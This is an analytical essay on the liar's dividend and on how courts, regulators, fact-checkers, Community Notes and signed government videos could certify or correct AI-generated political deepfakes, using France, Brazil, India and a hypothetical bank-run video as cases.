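Researchers have tested the strategy Donald Trump described when he said he might "just have to blame AI" for something bad. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants learned about real scandals involving politicians and then saw invented responses. The politician either stressed how hard it had become to know what was true or tried to rally supporters by blaming opponents for making up the story.

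Williamson's summary for a network of political scientists, *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*, reports that both kinds of false claim won politicians more support among voters of different parties and worked better than apologising or staying silent. The claims were much less effective against video evidence than against written reports. In a further experiment, a fact-check removed the politician's gains.

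Video may offer less protection now than it did then. The experiments predate the generators of 2025, and viewers in Sarfraz and colleagues' test often mistook real clips for AI. A politician who blames AI today has a more plausible claim than one who did so in 2022. The experiments also measured support immediately after an invented response, so they can't show whether the benefit would last through weeks of reporting or an opponent's rebuttal.

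A case from Sudan suggests that a politician's reputation also affects how people respond to a denial. On 16 July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol posted a statement saying that opponents had used AI to make a recording in which he and others appeared to express controversial views on the country's 2018 revolution and its leaders. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) compares reactions to his post with reactions to one that contained an actual deepfake. People trusted Ardol's post less, and many cited his bad reputation or demanded that he be held accountable. People who respond to a politician online aren't a representative sample, but their reaction shows that calling a recording fake can fail when the public already distrusts the speaker.

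A state certifier could make a politician more credible when he falsely calls a real recording fake. The American experiments tested politicians' own claims, and nobody seems to have tested the same false claim backed by a government agency. If that backing persuaded people who would have doubted the politician, politicians would gain more from lying. The fact-check that removed the politicians' gains also depended on somebody being free to contradict them, and contradicting them would be harder if platforms had to delete the recording.

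In *When “Fake News” Becomes Real* (2021), Chengli Wang and Haifeng Huang used survey experiments in China and found that people had less faith in the government when a story the authorities had denied turned out to be true. This gives an official certifier a reason to be honest, but a weak one if the truth may take years to emerge or the minister concerned expects to leave office first.

### The wording and scope of an official label

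These experiments are a rough guide for designing official labels. Most participants were Americans or Europeans who saw a few posts once, knew they were in a study and had a clear label in front of them. Real labels are often easier to miss. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), an audit of four platforms, found that Instagram sometimes puts the words "Likely made with AI" only in a post's description. Surveys also can't show whether people start to ignore labels after seeing hundreds of them, or how many people would share a post with friends outside a survey.

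If officials know that a claim is false, they should say so and identify the claim, since a "false" label lowered belief in headlines more than three times as much as an "AI-generated" one. For the forged speech about a tax on savings, a good label might read, "The finance minister did not announce this tax. AI imitated her voice." The label should link to the speech she actually gave. This wording includes both findings without implying that one proves the other.

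If officials know only that AI made or changed a file, the label should describe what AI did and avoid words such as "fake" and "misleading". A dubbed speech could carry the words "AI translated this speech into Tamil in the minister's voice". Altay and Gilardi's second experiment suggests that such an explanation could prevent much of the unwarranted disbelief. They tested headlines, though, so a video label would need its own trial.

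"Deepfake" is a poor label, partly because trained people disagree about which posts it fits. Two annotators who coded 453 posts for *Drowning in AI Slop* agreed 84% of the time on whether the word fit. Officials deciding thousands of cases would probably contradict each other often, and each contradiction would give the public a reason to doubt the next label.

A state labelling office should have a narrow scope, because every label on accurate content risks lowering belief in it. Labelling each AI-assisted public health leaflet, for example, could make good advice less credible. The office should focus on specific false claims that could cause serious harm, and publish a list of everything it has examined, including claims it confirmed and claims it couldn't settle. Readers could then see that most unlabelled posts haven't been checked. The "verified" tags in Pennycook and colleagues' experiment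 worked by removing uncertainty about which stories had been checked, but a government shouldn't try to tag every true story, because people might then distrust reporting that lacked its approval.

A government could test much of this before making any label compulsory. Singapore, for example, could randomly vary the wording of its targeted corrections and survey the recipients a month later. Independent researchers would need to run the survey and publish the results. They should also run a separate experiment with invented stories to test what happens when a notice is wrong, because the harm from a mistaken official label depends on how many people believe it.

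## Bodies other than the government that could certify

When a government is a party to a dispute, people have good reason to doubt its denial even if the denial is true. Courts, independent regulators, professional fact-checkers or ordinary platform users could decide instead, and some already do. Governments can also digitally sign their own videos, so that the public can recognise the genuine ones without an official ruling on anybody else's.

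### France's 48-hour procedure

France's 2018 law against the manipulation of information leaves the decision to a judge. From three months before the month of a national election until the result, a prosecutor, a candidate, a party or anyone else with an interest can ask the Paris court to stop a false claim from spreading online. The judge must rule within 48 hours. The order normally goes to the company hosting the post or, failing that, to internet providers.

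The Constitutional Council approved the procedure in December 2018 but narrowed it. The Sénat's *Étude d’impact* (2026), a government study written for a new bill, sets out the resulting conditions:

- Somebody must be able to prove objectively that the claim is false, which rules out opinions, parodies, partial inaccuracies and simple exaggerations.
- The falsity must be obvious, and so must the risk to the fairness of the vote.
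- The claim must be spreading deliberately, on a massive scale and by artificial or automated means, all three at once.
- The judge must choose the measure that restricts speech least.

These conditions answer most of Patel's objections to India's fact-check unit, because a judge hears the other side and must reject any case that isn't clear. But the other side is the platform, so the person who wrote the post may not be in court.

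By July 2026 the court had received only one request. In May 2019 two politicians asked it to remove a tweet in which the interior minister had described protesters' entry into a Paris hospital as an attack. The court refused because the tweet, though exaggerated, had some connection with real events. Nobody had spread it with bots or paid promotion, and critics had contradicted it immediately, so voters could make up their own minds.

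The judge was ruling on a minister's own statement, which a fact-check unit inside the minister's government would have been unlikely to review. But one refusal doesn't show whether judges could stop a real forgery campaign within 48 hours. A candidate would need evidence of bots or payments, and the platform holds most of that evidence.

In July 2026 the government proposed extending the procedure to all elections and creating a similar one for use outside election periods. The bill (Sénat, *Projet de loi relatif à la lutte contre les ingérences étrangères*, 2026) would cover obvious falsehoods that threaten grave and imminent harm to interests such as national security and the regular functioning of institutions. Anyone with an interest, presumably including the author, could ask the judge to change or withdraw an order. The Senate was still examining the bill on 20 October, and senators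 thought it did not go far enough (David, *La présidentielle déjà ciblée par « une centaine d’opérations » numériques d’ingérences étrangères*, 2026).

In its study, the government plans to evaluate the election procedure by whether removals increase. That is a poor measure, since a judge might be right to refuse most requests.

The study's main example of a dangerous falsehood outside an election is an AI-generated news report of a coup in France. A 17-year-old in Burkina Faso posted it on TikTok on 9 December 2025, according to News Central's *Burkinabe Teen Has No Regrets Over Fake Coup Video*. It then drew more than 12 million views on Facebook (Euronews, *Paris taken by a coup*, 2025). Facebook did not block it, and other heads of state believed it, according to heise online's *Fake news about coup*.

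The bill might not have covered this video either. It applies only to content spread by artificial or automated means, which the Paris court in 2019 took to mean things like paid promotion and bots. A teenager's video that millions of people watch because it is alarming may not qualify.

### Brazil's electoral court

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court is faster and much more powerful. It organises elections, writes their rules and judges disputes over them. On 20 October 2022, ten days before a presidential run-off, it adopted a rule giving platforms two hours, or one hour close to the vote, to remove content it had found false. Platforms that missed the deadline faced a fine of at least 100,000 reais for each further hour. The court's president could extend a ruling to identical copies elsewhere without a new case, which helps when a forgery reappears as fast as it is deleted.

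In February 2024 the court banned deepfakes from election campaigning, whether they harm or help a candidate and even if the person depicted consents. A candidate who breaks the ban can lose the candidacy or the seat. Because the ban also covers fakes that help a candidate, it avoids the bias that Mendez found in California's law. Campaigns must label other AI-generated material.

Critics object that the same judges on Brazil's electoral court write the rules, enforce them and hear the complaints. Three of the seven also sit on the Supreme Court, which refused to suspend the 2022 rule. In October 2022 the electoral court voted four to three to stop a film company from releasing a documentary about the 2018 stabbing of President Jair Bolsonaro until after the election. Blocking a film that the public has not seen is hard to reconcile with a power to correct falsehoods.

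The court's defenders reply that it was facing a president who attacked the voting system without evidence, and whose supporters stormed government buildings in January 2023. This is a strong argument for having a court that can rule quickly during a campaign, but a weaker one for letting that court define its own powers ten days before a vote.

### What would make a regulator independent

An independent regulator or election commission could handle more cases than a court and build up expertise. France's broadcasting regulator already has one such power. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, in the three months before an election the regulator can suspend a channel controlled or influenced by a foreign state if the channel deliberately spreads false information likely to affect the vote.

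A certifying body's independence depends first on who appoints its members. The French regulator, now called Arcom, has nine. The country's president names one, the presidents of the two houses of parliament name three each, and the two highest courts name one each. Each member serves a single six-year term. In India, under a 2023 law, a committee of the prime minister, a minister the prime minister picks, and the leader of the opposition selects election commissioners, so the government always has a majority. Earlier that year the Supreme Court had ordered that the chief justice hold the seat the minister now has.

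Funding matters almost as much. A ministry that sets the regulator's budget every year can punish an unwelcome ruling, so parliament should fix the budget for several years at a time. The regulator also needs the power to demand documents from ministries. Without it, even an impartial regulator would have had little evidence on the Aadhaar story beyond the ministry's tweet.

The regulator should publish its reasons and have a legal duty to show corrections to the people who saw its mistakes. India's Press Information Bureau deleted a post that had labelled a genuine recruitment notice "fake", but someone who had already read the post and decided not to apply would not learn from the deletion that the notice was real.

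### Professional fact-checkers

Fact-checkers expose many forgeries by finding the original recording. In February 2026 the Indian site BOOM examined a clip in which President Macron seemed to talk about India's deal for French Rafale fighter jets. Its staff compared the clip with a livestream of the press conference and with the two governments' joint statement, and found no such remarks in either. They then ran AI detectors, which also indicated that the clip was fake.

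Full Fact traced another fake Macron clip to a Bloomberg interview from May 2024. In the fake, he seemed to complain that police had stopped him in New York because he had recognised Palestine. Police had blocked his car to let Donald Trump's motorcade pass, so Full Fact confirmed the stop but rejected the words attributed to him. Such a detailed finding is more useful than the label "fake" alone, but it takes time and depends on somebody having published the genuine footage.

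Fact-checkers have no legal power, but Meta's programme gave their ratings some practical force. When a partner fact-checker rated a post false, Facebook attached a warning, showed the post to fewer people and looked for copies. Meta ended the programme in the United States in April 2025 and replaced it with notes written by users, which do not reduce a post's reach. American fact-checkers lost a source of income and, more importantly, a way to reach people who had seen a false post. The programme continued elsewhere, and Full Fact was still rating Facebook posts under it in autumn 2025.

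Fact-checking organisations that were independent of governments depended heavily on Meta. Meta had also exempted politicians' own posts from its programme, so its American partners could not have rated a president's AI-generated video of a bombing even before the company ended the programme in the United States in 2025.

### Notes written by users

On X, contributors write short notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes. A note appears to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The software doesn't ask contributors about their politics. It infers their viewpoints from past ratings, by finding the values that best fit this equation:

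predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". In the basic version of the system, a note appears if its helpfulness value reaches about 0.4. Suppose the overall average is 0.5 and the raters divide evenly into two camps. If one camp gives a note 1 and the other gives it 0, the viewpoint term explains the whole difference, and the note's helpfulness is zero. If both camps give it 0.9 on average, viewpoint explains nothing and the helpfulness is 0.4, so the note appears. (The real system also pulls every value towards zero, so a note needs somewhat better ratings than this.)

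The method makes it hard for one party to take over the notes, but it measures agreement rather than truth, so a correct note may never appear if the camps disagree about its subject.

The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, examined Community Notes on X up to March 2025 and found that more than 90% never reached the public. In early 2025, published notes took an average of 14 days to appear, though a few very late notes may have raised that average a lot. X began letting AI programs draft notes in July 2025, with people still rating them, so newer notes may appear sooner.

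How much a community note reduces sharing depends largely on how quickly it appears. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* that a note cut reposts by 46% after it appeared, but by only 12% over the post's whole life, because most of the sharing had already happened.

### Governments signing their own videos

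A ministry can attach signed provenance data to everything it publishes and post the matching public key on its website, so that anyone can check that a video came from the ministry. This does not involve judging other people's videos, and a newspaper or an opposition party can sign its own output in the same way. Governments already do something similar with documents. France, for example, signs the electronic edition of its official gazette.

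A signed video can still contain a lie, and a ministry can decline to sign footage that embarrasses it. If a platform strips the signed record, viewers have to find the original on the ministry's site.

Journalists, bystanders and leakers also film ministers, so genuine footage can lack a government signature. If officials began to treat "we did not sign it" as a denial, the system would help politicians dismiss real footage as fake, a benefit known as the liar's dividend. Formal acts are different because a law could make a signature a condition of their validity. For example, an order closing a bank could take effect only when the ministry publishes it with a signature. A missing signature would then show that no such order was in force, though it would not show what the minister had said in private.

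The table compares these options on the points that matter to somebody whose post is in dispute.

| Certifier | Independence from the government | Speed | Access to evidence | Legal force | Appeal | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French court | High | 48 hours, before elections only | What the parties bring | Binding | Higher court | One case by July 2026 |
| Brazil's electoral court | High, but it writes its own rules | Hours | What the parties bring | Binding, with hourly fines | Mostly to the same court | Covers identical copies |
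| Independent regulator | Depends on appointments and budget | Days or weeks | Good, if it can demand documents | Depends on the law | Courts | Limited by staff |
| Fact-checkers | High, but they depend on funders | Hours or days | Public records and interviews | None | Request for a correction | Limited by staff |
| Users' notes | High | Hours or days | Public links | None | Further ratings | Many posts, but few notes appear |
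| Signed government videos | None | Immediate | First-hand | None | None needed | The government's own output |

### A bank closure at 9 p.m.

Suppose somebody in France posts a fabricated video of the finance minister at 9 p.m. on a weekday in December 2026. In it, the minister announces that a large bank will not open in the morning and advises customers to move their savings tonight. The hour makes the story more believable, because authorities prefer to close failing banks when markets are shut. Customers can react at once, since euro-area banks must now offer transfers that arrive within seconds, day or night. The easiest way for a worried customer to test the video is to move the money, and if enough people do that, the bank is in trouble.

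The times below are estimates.

| When | Who | What they can say or do |
|---|---|---|
| By about 9.30 p.m. | The finance ministry | Publish a signed video in which the minister denies it |
| By about 10 p.m. | The bank and its supervisor | Confirm that the bank will open as usual |
| By about midnight | Journalists and fact-checkers | Report that all three deny it, and show the original footage if the forger reused any |
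| During the night | The platform, after a complaint or a trusted flagger's report | Remove the video or leave it up |
| From midnight to the next evening, if at all | Contributors on X | Attach a note that links to the denials |
| The next day at the earliest | A judge in ordinary emergency proceedings | Order the removal of the video |
| Months later | A regulator | Decide whether the platform managed the risk properly |

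The ministry and the bank can speak first because they know the answer, but both would have a motive to deny a real closure. In May 2011 a spokesman for Jean-Claude Juncker, who chaired the euro-area finance ministers, denied that a secret meeting about Greece was taking place that evening. The meeting was taking place, and the spokesman later said he had been told to deny it. The ministry's denial will therefore be more credible once reporters have checked it with the supervisor and with people inside the bank, so the midnight report matters even though it contains nothing new.

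The platform could act on the minister's complaint that the video impersonates her, and nobody would have to rule on whether the bank is sound. Since 2024, French criminal law has covered realistic AI-generated depictions of a person published without consent or disclosure. The platform may still refuse, as Facebook did at first with the coup video.

A French judge could not use the 48-hour procedure in December. If the presidential election takes place in April 2027, the procedure becomes available on 1 January. The bank or the minister would then have to show both an obvious falsehood and an obvious threat to the fairness of the vote, and the judge would have up to 48 hours from the request to rule.

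The new bill might not help either. According to its accompanying study, the procedure would protect the essential elements of France's economic potential, but the bill's list of protected interests omits them. The bank's lawyers would have to argue that a run on one bank threatened national security or the functioning of institutions.

That leaves ordinary emergency proceedings, where a bank facing a run could easily show imminent damage. According to the Sénat study, these can take several weeks and set the judge no deadline, although a judge can summon the parties within hours in urgent cases. The study also gives an average of about seven months for takedown suits outside elections, but this makes the ordinary courts look slower than they are, since its own table shows 2.4 months for first-instance decisions in 2024 and 7.7 months for appeals. Either way, an order would probably arrive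 after the worst of the withdrawals.

In Singapore, a minister could order a correction added to the post that same night. In Brazil, during a campaign, the electoral court could have the video removed within hours if it decided the video affected the election.

Suppose instead that the video is genuine. The minister said those words in a private meeting, and somebody there filmed her on a phone. The ministry's denial at 9.30 p.m. could be identical, and the bank might support it in good faith, not knowing the truth. Fact-checkers would find no original to compare with the video, and a detector might wrongly flag a dim, compressed recording as AI-made. A Singaporean minister could still order a correction. A French judge could not order the video's removal unless it was obviously false. Reporters could spend the next day looking for somebody else who had been in the room.
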